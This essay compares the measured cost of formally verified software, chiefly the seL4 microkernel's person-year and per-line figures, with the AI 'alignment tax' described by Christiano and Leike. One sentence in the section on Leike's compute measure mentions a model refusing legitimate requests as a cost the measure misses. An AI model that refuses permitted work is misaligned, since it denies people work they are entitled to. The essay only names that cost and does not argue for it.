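# What the cost of verified software tells us about the size of the alignment tax

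## The two costs being compared

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets a precise statement of what it must do. Engineers use it for software whose failure would be dangerous or very expensive, often alongside certification, in which an outside body approves a product and how its makers developed it. People have built such software for decades, so figures exist for the cost of both verification and certification.

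AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for a similar cost, the extra cost of making an AI system aligned (roughly, making it try to do what people want of it) or controllable, relative to building it without that effort. Methods for aligning the most capable systems are still imperfect, so nobody knows the full cost, and it is tempting to use the software figures as a substitute.

### What a proof covers

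Sorting a list of numbers is about the smallest task that shows what verification involves. The textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* starts with a program of roughly ten lines that puts each number into its place among those already in order. A programmer would normally test the program, and the chapter includes one test, in which the program turns 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. This shows that the program sorts that list correctly, but even after a thousand more tests, infinitely many lists would remain untried.

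A proof can cover every possible input, but it needs a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For sorting, the specification has two parts: for every list of numbers, the output must be in order, and it must be a rearrangement of the input. The second part is easy to forget, but without it, a program that always returned an empty list would count as correct, since an empty list has no numbers out of order.

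The proof is short. The first step is to show that inserting a number into an ordered list keeps the list in order and neither loses nor duplicates anything. The program clearly sorts the empty list correctly. If it correctly sorts every list of some length, the facts about insertion guarantee that it also correctly sorts every list one number longer, so it works for lists of any length. People write these steps in a proof assistant, a program that checks each one. The chapter uses Rocq, then called Coq.

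The computer cannot check whether the specification matches what people wanted. In the chapter's words, "you can't prove that you have the right specification." A partial remedy is to write a second definition of "in order" and prove that it is equivalent to the first. The first definition compares each number with its neighbour, and the second compares every earlier number with every later one. Proving the program correct directly from the second is much harder, and a later edition, Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, presents this as its lesson. Even for ten lines of code, the labour of a proof depends on how skilfully someone words the specification, so it is not a fixed property of the program.

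Proof can also reveal faults that testing has missed. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017), de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to verify TimSort, Java's standard sorting program, and found such a fault. TimSort divides its input into stretches that are already in order, keeps a list of their lengths, and merges stretches as it goes. Each length is supposed to exceed the sum of the next two. This rule keeps the list short even for an enormous input, so the programmers reserved only 40 slots for it. But the program checked the rule only at the end of the list. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. TimSort merges the 25 and the 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It finds that 80 exceeds 45 plus 30 and stops, although 120 is now less than 80 plus 45. The researchers used such violations to build an input of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 slots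 and crashed the program. Java's maintainers had already repaired this part of the program after an earlier bug report and listed the problem as fixed.

The researchers then proved that a corrected version always finishes without crashing, but not that it sorts. De Gouw and de Boer report that even this narrower proof took more than two million inference steps, thousands of which people had to supply by hand. When someone describes a program as "verified", it therefore helps to check which property was proved, because a proof that took less work may simply establish a weaker property.

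### Certification and the trusted computing base

Proof, testing and review can each provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that a system has a stated property, and certification usually draws on a mix of them. A certification standard typically defines several assurance levels, each of which sets how much evidence the developer must provide. The strictest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computing products, also requires a "simple" design (Klein 2009), so a developer aiming for that level may have to leave out features as well as do extra work.

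Some parts of a system need more assurance than others. Heiser (2025), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, defines the trusted computing base as the part that must operate correctly for the whole system to be secure. The *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, explicitly includes hardware and firmware as well as software. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has unrestricted control of the machine. It contains about 20 million lines of code, and a fault anywhere in it can give an attacker control of the whole system. A microkernel such as seL4, one of the best-known verified programs, gives only about 10,000 lines that level of control and runs the rest in separate compartments.

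Verification is affordable mainly because engineers can concentrate the expensive work on a small core. But a microkernel provides almost no services, so someone has to write or adapt the device drivers, file systems and network software that Linux includes, which Heiser calls "significant work". A budget that counts only the proof leaves this work out. The core can also still fail after it has been verified. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* describes the assumptions behind a proof as the place where faults can still occur. Typical assumptions are that the hardware behaves as its manual describes and that somebody has configured the system properly.

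### The alignment tax

The earliest use of "alignment tax" recorded in Wiktionary is from a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The talk, published in text form as *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano 2020), separates alignment from competence. An AI system that tries to help but makes mistakes is incompetent, while one that pursues something its users do not want is misaligned, even if it makes no mistakes. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* that the tax in this scheme applies only to alignment. Software assurance is mostly about making sure programs do their job without error, which is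 closer to competence in Christiano's terms, so the two costs are not for quite the same thing.

If the alignment tax is zero, an aligned system is as good and as cheap as an unaligned one, and a developer has no reason to deploy the unaligned one. If the tax is total, aligning the system makes it useless, and the developer must choose between an unaligned system and none. Most people who use the term expect something in between. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could be below zero, because alignment work could make systems more useful than they would otherwise be.

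The size of the tax matters most when developers compete. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears the cost immediately, while the harm it avoids might never have happened. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* points out that, before anything has gone wrong, the danger of losing to a faster rival is more vivid than the danger of causing harm. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily switch. Leike's example was DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. Leike conceded that the products also differed in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

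Broadly, either companies and governments can become more willing to pay the alignment tax, for instance through standards that bind every competitor, or researchers can try to reduce it. An estimate of the tax matters for both approaches, since a 5% cost would require much less coordination than a 500% cost.

### Three taxes and their software counterparts

Some writers use "alignment tax" only for lost capability, but Leike's wider definition has three parts. Performance taxes are what the finished system loses compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning it, such as researcher time, computing power and payment for human feedback. Time-to-deployment taxes are the calendar time it takes to get from a trained model to one aligned enough to release. Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) had earlier divided the problem in much the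 same way, into performance, cost and date.

Each part has a rough equivalent in software.

| Part of the alignment tax | What the developer gives up | Software counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Capability, speed or usefulness of the finished system | Runtime penalty: the assured program runs more slowly |
| Development | Researcher time, compute and data | Engineering effort on specification, proof, testing and review |
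| Time to deployment | Months between having a model and releasing it | Certification delay |

The performance tax is the hardest to express as a single number because it differs from one capability to the next. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports tests of a method for adjusting the strength of alignment. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 cut a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 82.2 to 65.5 and raised its score on a truthfulness test from 56.4 to 61.1. That model was Qwen2.5-7B. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost only about two points in mathematics.

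Leike proposed converting such losses into computing power. If the aligned model needs T% more computation at runtime to match the score of the unaligned one, the tax is T%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. One that must generate four answers on a tenth of its tasks has a tax of 40% by Leike's arithmetic, or 30% if one of the four counts as the answer it would have given anyway. This measure resembles a runtime penalty, so the performance row is the easiest of the three to compare, at least where extra computation restores what the model lost. The measure does not help with a model that refuses legitimate requests, or with a certified product that lacks a feature because its design had to stay simple.

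Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that aligning InstructGPT, the 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times smaller or larger. A fixed cost like this is a proportionally larger tax on a cheap model than on an expensive one, though Leike added that developers of expensive models have reason to spend more on alignment.

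The time figures also date from that period. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could get a good result within three because it could reuse data and code. Leike did not think this trend could simply continue, since more capable models would at some point need new techniques. Certification delay resembles this tax because both keep a working product off the market. But preparing for certification also takes engineers' hours, so adding up the rows of the table could count those hours twice.

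### Multipliers and baselines

The simplest way to put software and AI on one scale is the cost multiplier, which is the cost of the assured system divided by the cost of the unassured one:

cost multiplier = assured cost ÷ baseline cost

The tax is the multiplier minus 1, so a multiplier of 1.5 is a tax of 50%. The difficulty is with the multiplier's denominator, the baseline cost.

Suppose a company makes the software for a railway crossing. A prototype that works in a demonstration would take one person-year (the work of one person for one year). A carefully designed and tested product, without any proof, would take four person-years. The same product with a proof that the barrier is always down when a train passes would take six. Measured against the prototype, the multiplier is 6 and the tax is 500%. Measured against the well-engineered product, the multiplier is 1.5 and the tax is 50%.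 The verified system is the same in both comparisons, but the first tax includes all the ordinary engineering that the prototype lacked, while the second includes only the work that the proof adds. For a company that fears being undercut, the relevant baseline is whatever its competitors would sell.

The choice of baseline can determine whether an alignment tax is positive or negative. A raw pretrained language model is awkward to use because it is trained only to predict text, not to help anyone. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike concluded that, compared with the raw model, the tax on usability was well below zero for most purposes. The tax for the same training could still be positive if the baseline were a rival's polished assistant with fewer safeguards.

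The total cost also depends on how much of the system the multiplier applies to. Leike considered a future in which AI systems do the alignment research for each new generation of models, and supposed that this work would cost 1% of the new model's development budget. A tax of 1,000% on the research, which is a multiplier of 11, would raise its cost to only 11% of that budget. Leike thought that taxes of ten or even a hundred times might be tolerable in such work, where no customer is comparing prices. Similarly, verifying a small trusted computing base can multiply the cost of that part many times but add only modestly to the cost of the whole system. However, a multiplier measured on ten thousand lines of code is a poor guide to the cost of a system in which every part needs assurance.

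People have reasoned from one field to the other. Yudkowsky has argued, partly by analogy with software projects, that an aligned AI would take at least 50% longer or two years longer to build, whichever is less. Can the multipliers for proved and certified software be used to estimate the alignment tax, and if so, which of its three parts do they estimate, and against which baseline?

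## Accounts of single projects: what fully verified systems cost to build

The seL4 microkernel has an unusually detailed cost record. Researchers at NICTA, a government-funded Australian research centre, designed the kernel and finished the main proof of its correctness in July 2009. They have published effort figures several times since, and people have used those figures to argue that verification makes software two, five, ten or 25 times as expensive. The multipliers differ because they use different baselines and because only some include the cost of tools that later projects could reuse.

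### What the seL4 team proved

The team proved functional correctness, which means that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels of detail:

- The abstract specification describes the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel, but not how the kernel carries it out. It takes 4,900 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle.
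- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, in 13,000 lines. The team wrote a working prototype in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle.
- The C code, about 8,700 lines, is the program that actually runs. Programmers wrote it by hand from the prototype, because an automatic translation would have left them little room to tune it for speed.

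The proof first shows that the executable specification allows only behavior that the abstract specification allows. It then shows that the C code behaves only in ways the executable specification allows, so the C code also stays within the abstract specification.

Both steps work by pairing states. Suppose the C code and the executable specification match, with the same threads waiting and the same memory in use. The team had to prove that, whatever the C code does next, the specification permits a step after which the two match again. If this is true of every possible step, the C code can never depart from the specification.

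About 80% of the effort in the first step went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that must hold before and after every operation. For example, if a kernel keeps its waiting threads in a list where each entry points to the next and previous ones, an invariant might state that all the backward pointers are right. Proving this means checking the rest of the kernel as well as the code that edits the list, because any other part could damage the list by accident. A microkernel makes this difficult because its parts depend so heavily on each other.

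If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, loop forever while handling a request, or suffer a buffer overflow. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and cache handling were correct, and left out the code that starts the machine. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a summary page from the research group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines.

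Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Part of the effort spent on the proof therefore replaced debugging that an ordinary project would also have had to do.

### Where the person-years went

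Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break down the effort as follows.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | 2.0 |
| C code | 0.2 |
| Reusable tools, proof libraries and frameworks | 9.0 |
| The two specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8.0 |
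| Proof from executable specification to C code | 3.0 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and verifying it took 20.5, nine of which went into work that other projects could reuse. The team expected that, with the tools and experience it had gained, verifying a similar kernel would take six person-years, or eight including the time to write it.

Trustworthy Systems gives rounder numbers, about 25 person-years for the whole project and under ten for a repeat. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the 25 include exploratory work and models the team later abandoned, which probably accounts for most of the difference from 22.7. None of these figures is very precise. The 2014 paper calls its numbers for the kernel and the main proof rough, conservative estimates, and the team counted each person's effort week by week only for some of the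 later work.

That later work added 8.5 person-years, bringing the total to about 31. It included proofs of security properties, a proof that the compiled machine code matches the C code, and a proof covering a faster way for programs to exchange messages. One of the security proofs, which showed that no program can change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that it would have taken about ten times as long directly on the C code. The team could instead reason about the much simpler abstract specification, because the main proof had already tied the code to it.

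Every change to a verified kernel means repairing the proof. Small optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new request that combined several existing ones took a day to design and build, and up to a quarter of a person-month to verify. The worst case was a change that let the kernel create single-use permissions to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke facts that much of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. But the verified code no longer needed fixes for implementation bugs, which are a large part of ordinary maintenance. The team could not estimate the overall effort that changes require, so nobody knows whether seL4's multiplier rises or falls over the kernel's lifetime.

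### How one project yields multipliers from 2 to 25

The most direct calculation divides the cost of the whole project by the cost of designing and writing the kernel:

(2.2 + 20.5) ÷ 2.2 ≈ 10

Without the nine person-years of reusable tools, the multiplier is (2.2 + 11.5) ÷ 2.2, or about 6.

But 2.2 person-years is too low a baseline for a finished product, because the C code still contained those 144 bugs. The 2014 paper gives two alternatives. A team in Karlsruhe, which had gained experience on an earlier kernel, spent about six person-years building Pistachio, an unverified microkernel. SLOCCount, a program that estimates development effort from the length of the code, puts a conventionally engineered seL4 at four person-years.

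Gernot Heiser, who led the research group, preferred the comparison with Pistachio. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a 2016 post on the blog microkerneldude, he wrote that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio. The 2014 figures agree if the tools are left out (13.7 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.3). He added that the Pistachio team had experimented less with its kernel's design, and that Pistachio's cost excluded the work of finding bugs after release. Both points suggest that the true multiplier is lower.

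The lowest figure, 2, is the eight person-years predicted for a repeat divided by SLOCCount's estimate of four. Nobody has actually spent either amount of effort. Dividing the same eight person-years by the roughly two that the kernel itself would take gives a multiplier of about 4. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) revisited the 2014 analysis and concluded that verification costs "about a factor of five" more than good conventional engineering of embedded systems. Their figure appears to include the tools, because 22.7 person-years divided by SLOCCount's four is 5.7.

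The claim of 25 times comes from Chisnall's *seL4*, an introduction to the kernel for programmers. Chisnall attributed the number to NICTA's data and described the baseline as a system with "no verification, testing, or QA". When someone cited the article on the seL4 developers' mailing list in 2015, Heiser replied that he had no idea where the factor came from. Toby Murray (2015), another member of the team, suggested an explanation. Around 2012, when Chisnall was writing, people often quoted 25 person-years as the total for seL4. Murray also recalled an old estimate by Andrew Tanenbaum that a simple kernel like MINIX takes about one person-year to design and write. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 25. Murray thought this showed "the meaninglessness of comparing effort for verified software to that for rubbish", and pointed out that seL4 and MINIX are very different kernels.

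| Cost of the verified kernel | Baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 25 person-years, whole project | 1, a simple kernel with little or no testing | 25 |
| 22.7, including tools | 2.2, seL4's own design and code | 10 |
| 13.7, without tools | 2.2, seL4's own design and code | 6 |
| 22.7, including tools | 4, SLOCCount's estimate | 5.7 |
| 22.7, including tools | 6, Pistachio | 3.8 |
| 13.7, without tools | 4, SLOCCount's estimate | 3.4 |
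| 13.7, without tools | 6, Pistachio | 2.3 |
| 8, predicted for a repeat | 4, SLOCCount's estimate | 2 |

For most purposes, the sensible baseline is a well-engineered kernel, which takes four or six person-years. Compared with that, seL4 took 2.3 to 3.4 times as much work excluding the tools and 3.8 to 5.7 times as much including them. The development tax was therefore roughly 130–240% without the tools and 280–470% with them.

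Whether to include the tools in the cost depends on whether a team can reuse existing ones. A company that wants to verify another microkernel can use what NICTA built, so the lower range is more relevant. A team that has to invent its methods along the way is in the position NICTA was in before 2009 and should expect a cost closer to the higher range. OpenAI has been in both positions, since its alignment work became much faster once it could reuse data and code.

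### Why the cost per line is sometimes $700 and sometimes under $400

People often quote seL4's cost in dollars per line of code, and the published figures for this also disagree. Klein's paper on verified systems gives about $700 per line. The 2014 paper gives $362, which Heiser's blog post reports as "less than $400".

The obvious explanation would be that the higher figure includes the reusable tools and the lower one does not. Heiser's post does describe the lower figure as leaving out one-off investments in tools and proof libraries. But Klein and colleagues calculated $362 from all 22.7 person-years, and these include the nine spent on tools. The real difference becomes clear from working out what each paper assumed a person-year costs:

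$700 × 8,700 lines ÷ 25 person-years ≈ $244,000 per person-year

$362 × 8,700 lines ÷ 22.7 person-years ≈ $139,000 per person-year

The amount of work differs by only about 10%, while the price of labour differs by about 75%. The earlier price may have included overheads such as offices and management, but that is a guess. At the later price, the project would have cost about $220 per line, excluding its tools.

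Similar dollar figures can therefore represent very different amounts of work. Klein also gives a cost of "less than $350" per line, which looks close to $362 but covers only the 12 person-years spent verifying the kernel itself, at the higher price of labour.

Predictions of what a repeat would cost vary for the same reason. Klein expected about $230 per line, and the 2014 paper's estimate was $127. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) gives a third estimate, from the defence contractor General Dynamics, which was building products on microkernels, and its partners at NICTA. They started from $362 per line for the correctness proof and $78 for the security proofs, and estimated that a similar effort could by then cost half as much, or about $200, which they called comparable to the cost of low-assurance software. Heiser's slides (2015) put Pistachio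 at $200 per line and seL4 at $400.

The $200 for the verified kernel is a forecast, whereas the Karlsruhe team actually spent its $200. Dividing one by the other would give a misleading multiplier of 1 and a tax of zero. Person-years are a safer unit than dollars for this reason, although they hide differences in skill. The 2009 paper's certification cost of $10,000 per line is a misprint for $1,000.

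### Other verified systems

Several other teams have published the size of their projects and the effort they took. CompCert is a verified compiler for C, built by Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute INRIA. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, and CompCert's proof guarantees that the translated program behaves as the original did. IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project, verified a replication library and a data store, both designed to run across several computers at once. BilbyFs is a file system for flash memory from the group that built seL4.

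In *Atmosphere*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) verified a new kernel written in the programming language Rust. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had AI agents write most of a proof for xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that students use in programming exercises.

| System | Code (lines) | Proof (lines) | Effort | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
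| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 | 200,000 | 22.7 person-years, including tools | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| CompCert (2009) | about 5,900 | about 36,000, including language definitions | 3 person-years | Compiled programs behave like their source |
| IronFleet (2015) | 5,100 | 39,300 | 3.7 person-years, including the method | Both programs follow their specifications and keep making progress |
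| BilbyFs (2016) | 1,350 | 13,000 | 9.25 person-months | Two file-system operations match their specification |
| Atmosphere (2025) | 6,000 | about 20,000 | under 2.5 person-years, of which 1.5 on verification | The kernel matches its specification |
| xv6 (2026) | 6,657 | 1.6 million | 102 days, including the framework | The kernel and some programs never misbehave in specified ways |

Of these projects, only seL4 yields a clear cost multiplier. CompCert's developers wrote the compiler inside the proof assistant Rocq, so the three person-years cover both programming and proving. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports that the project had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years, again without separating programming from proving. IronFleet's 3.7 person-years cover inventing the method, writing both programs and proving them correct.

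Atmosphere seems more promising, since its developers spent 1.5 person-years on verification and one on everything else. But the one person-year went into parts of the system that the team did not verify, so dividing the total of 2.5 person-years by it does not give a multiplier for verification. Calculating one would require knowing how long the 6,000 verified lines would have taken to write without any proof.

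BilbyFs took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4, according to the microkerneldude post. The group wrote BilbyFs in its own language, Cogent. The Cogent compiler translates a program into C and automatically produces a proof that the C matches it, so people only have to prove that the Cogent program meets its specification. For seL4, the corresponding proof about the C code took three of the 11 person-years spent on the kernel's own proofs.

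Both figures exclude work on tools, which for BilbyFs included creating Cogent. Effort also varied widely around the average. The code that converts data to and from its stored form took 4.5 person-months for about 850 lines, or 0.4 person-years per thousand lines. The operation that saves pending changes to the flash memory took 3.75 person-months for about 300 lines, or 1.0 person-years per thousand, which is not far below the figure for seL4. Heiser warned against reading much into such small samples, because proof effort tends to grow faster than code size.

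Later projects have needed less proof per line of code. The ratio of proof to code was over 20 to 1 for seL4, about 8 to 1 for IronFleet and 3.3 to 1 for Atmosphere. The case studies in *Verus* (2024), a paper on the Rust verification tool that Atmosphere uses, come to about 5 to 1. Much of the improvement probably comes from tools that automate routine proof steps and from languages such as Rust, which rule out many memory errors before the proof begins.

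For xv6 the ratio of proof to code is about 240 to 1, yet the work took 102 days. When agents write the proof and a computer checks it, the proof's length no longer indicates how much people worked. Even if both researchers had worked on nothing else in that time, their labour would total little more than half a person-year, excluding the cost of running the agents. The kernel was also harder to verify in one respect, because its programmers had not designed it for verification. Chisnall wrote in the seL4 article that verifying an existing system is much more expensive than designing one for verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the kernel produces no forbidden output, but they did not prove that it always produces an output or that one program cannot learn another's secrets.

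### Experts, small programs and no unverified twin

The teams behind these figures chose their own projects and were among the most skilled in the world at verification. Cook's *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* cites a survey of 32 verified systems in real use, which found that even the largest efforts needed dedicated teams of verification experts and several person-years. A company with ordinary programmers would have to hire or train such experts, and the published effort figures do not include that cost.

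Failed projects also tend to be missing from the record, because an unfinished proof has no cost per line. In the 1970s a team at UCLA tried to verify a secure version of Unix and had completed about 20% of its code proofs after five person-years. Much later, the Verisoft XT project set out to prove correct Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets several operating systems share one computer. It gave up that goal and demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised program instead. Klein and colleagues mention both cases in their review of earlier work. An organisation deciding whether to start a verification project should allow for the chance of such an outcome, which an average over completed projects leaves out.

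All the systems in the table are also small. The largest has 8,700 lines, while the Linux kernel has tens of millions. It is hard to tell which way this biases the multipliers. Klein thought application software might be easier to verify per line than a microkernel, because programmers can divide it into more independent parts. But he considered full proofs for systems of millions of lines out of reach at the time.

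To measure how many times more a verified system costs to build, we would need to compare it with an unverified system that has the same features and was built by a similar team. BilbyFs comes closest to allowing this comparison. One developer wrote it both in ordinary C and in Cogent, so the two versions do the same job and differ mainly in how easy they are to verify. But Cogent was still changing while the developers worked, and they also spent time building its libraries and tools, so the team concluded that it could not accurately estimate how long BilbyFs would have taken to write in a finished version of Cogent.

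## Statistics across projects: how cost grows with size and required reliability

The seL4 multipliers describe a kernel of under 9,000 lines, so applying them to a larger program requires knowing how proof effort grows with size. The group behind seL4 found in its own records that effort rose in proportion to the length of the proof, and that proof length rose with roughly the square of the size of the statement being proved. Ordinary software takes only slightly more effort per line as it grows, so the verification multiplier increases with size.

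### Effort and the length of a proof

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, extracted size and effort data from the history of nine projects connected with seL4. According to Klein and colleagues, six of these were proofs and three were specifications. The researchers measured size in lines of Isabelle and effort in person-weeks, and a straight line fitted the data well, with an R² of 0.914. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.)

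They also compared the effort reported for 24 contributions by individuals with the number of lines each person had changed, including lines that were later rewritten. The relationship was again close to linear (R² = 0.93), but the effort per line was significantly different. A productivity figure therefore depends on whether it is based on the lines in the finished proof or on every line changed along the way.

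Nine projects from one group, all using the same proof assistant, are a narrow basis for a general rule. The rule is also hard to use when planning a project, because nobody knows how long a proof will be until it is finished.

### Why the length grows with the square

A manager would like to estimate a proof's length before it is written, for example from the statement to be proved. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, looked for a relationship between statements and the length of their proofs in 15,018 lemmas, the smaller statements proved on the way to a main theorem. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proofs and two other projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

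They measured a statement's size by counting the different definitions needed to express it. If a lemma mentions a "valid" thread, and the definition of "valid" relies on ten others, those ten count too. They measured a proof's size by adding its own lines to those of every lemma it depends on within the same project. A three-line proof that uses an 11-line lemma therefore has a size of 14.

*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives the following quadratic fits. The last two columns describe each project's main theorem.

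| Project | R², all definitions | R², used definitions only | Used definitions in main theorem | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 0.845 | 0.937 | 949 | 32,214 |
| seL4, executable to abstract specification | 0.724 | 0.799 | 1,746 | 67,856 |
| seL4 access control | 0.735 | 0.889 | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| seL4 information flow | 0.154 | 0.730 | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads, a Java-like language | 0.457 | 0.694 | 453 | 39,821 |
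| SAT solvers, programs for logic problems | 0.798 | 0.802 | 57 | 21,788 |

The first fit for information flow was very poor because some lemmas mentioned the kernel's whole abstract specification but stated something much more general. For example, stating "either the kernel is in this state or it is not" takes hundreds of definitions, but the proof needs none of them. Matichuk corrected for this by leaving out definitions that the proof never used, which improved the fit for every project. But the correction requires a finished proof, so the corrected measure cannot be used to forecast costs. Klein and colleagues suggest that an engineer could approximate the measure beforehand by removing definitions that are obviously irrelevant.

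Matichuk also tried other curves. Straight lines and exponentials fitted badly, and a cubic curve was only marginally better than a quadratic one.

The square has an intuitive explanation. Suppose a kernel has 20 operations and its designers want 50 invariants to hold. Verifying it means showing that each operation preserves each invariant, which takes 1,000 checks. Doubling both numbers quadruples the checks to 4,000.

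The relationship is less certain than 15,018 data points suggest. Lemmas in the same project are far from independent observations because they build on one another, so the same lines of proof count towards many of them. The curves also differ greatly between projects. The main theorems for seL4's invariants and access control need a similar number of definitions, but the invariants theorem took four times as many lines to prove.

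The rule does not hold for proofs in general either. Klein and colleagues report that Blanchette's team studied the entire Archive and found a good quadratic fit (R² above 0.7) in only about 50 of some 200 entries, though software verification was especially well represented among the entries that fitted well. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is an exception from mathematics, since it takes one line to state but went unproved for over 350 years. A programmer could write a short program whose correctness depends on it.

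### What happens when a specification doubles

The fitted curves show how fast the work grows. For seL4's invariants, Matichuk's curve is

lines of proof = 0.04325 × s² − 4.399 × s + 100.4

where s is the number of used definitions. A statement with 450 definitions needs about 6,900 lines of proof, and one with 900 needs about 31,200, or 4.5 times as many. On the curve for the step from the executable to the abstract specification, the same doubling takes the proof from about 4,600 lines to 16,200, which is 3.5 times as many. Since effort is proportional to length, doubling the specification roughly quadruples the work.

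Klein and colleagues report that, across the requests that seL4 handles, the length of the executable specification rose linearly with the length of the C code, with a correlation of 0.95. If all three relationships hold, proving a program with twice as much code takes about four times the effort. They caution that the three studies did not measure exactly the same things. In particular, nobody had shown that the number of definitions in a lemma tracks the number of lines in a specification.

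To see what this does to a cost multiplier, suppose that a 10,000-line program takes four person-years to engineer well and another eight to verify. If ordinary engineering grows in proportion to size and proof grows with its square, larger programs cost:

| Lines of code | Ordinary engineering (person-years) | Proof (person-years) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 32 | 5 |
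| 40,000 | 16 | 128 | 9 |

No single multiplier describes all three programs, even with the same people, methods and standard. A multiplier of three would underestimate the cost of the largest by a factor of three. Matichuk drew a similar conclusion for real systems. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and over 500,000 lines of proof, so a program of 100,000 lines would probably need tens of millions of lines of proof.

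The same reasoning undermines the ratio of proof to code, which people often use to compare verification projects. Heiser calls it "a meaningless metric" in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (microkerneldude, 2025), because it ignores how much the specification demands and assumes that proof size grows linearly with code size. The post gives sizes for several verified systems, including the kernel CertiKOS, the hypervisor SeKVM (which lets operating systems share a machine) and Ironclad, a set of secure applications. The last column below divides proof size by the square of specification size, both in thousands of lines.

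| System | Specification (lines) | Proof (lines) | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 3,500 | 33,000 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The seL4 figure covers only the proof that people wrote by hand. seL4's proof-to-code ratio is three times SeKVM's, but after adjusting for seL4's larger specification, it needed slightly less proof than SeKVM. Ironclad still needed the least, probably because its developers used automated provers. Some of the fall in proof-to-code ratios since seL4 may therefore reflect simpler specifications as well as better tools. With so few systems, the last column is only a rough check.

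### Dividing a system into modules

Quadratic growth is much less of a problem if engineers can verify parts of a system separately. Suppose a specification has size S, and its proof costs S². If it splits into k equal modules, each has size S/k, and the total cost is

k × (S/k)² = S²/k

Splitting a program into four independent modules would thus cut the proof to a quarter of its size. The 40,000-line program in the example above would take 32 person-years to prove instead of 128, and the multiplier would return to 3.

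Heiser, who gives this derivation, calls it vastly oversimplified. The modules' specifications will almost certainly add up to more than the original specification, because each one has to include what its module needs from the others. Someone also has to prove that the modules together do what the whole system should.

Some systems cannot be divided. The parts of seL4 are tightly entangled, and Heiser jokes that a microkernel is the "black gunk" left once the easy parts are gone. seL4 is therefore probably expensive to verify for its size, but a large system whose parts interact as closely would be far more expensive.

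### Upkeep

The statistics above cover only the first proof of a system, not later repairs. By 2017, the seL4 proofs had roughly tripled to over 600,000 lines, while the kernel had grown only slightly. Much of the growth came from proofs of new properties, which changes to the code can also break.

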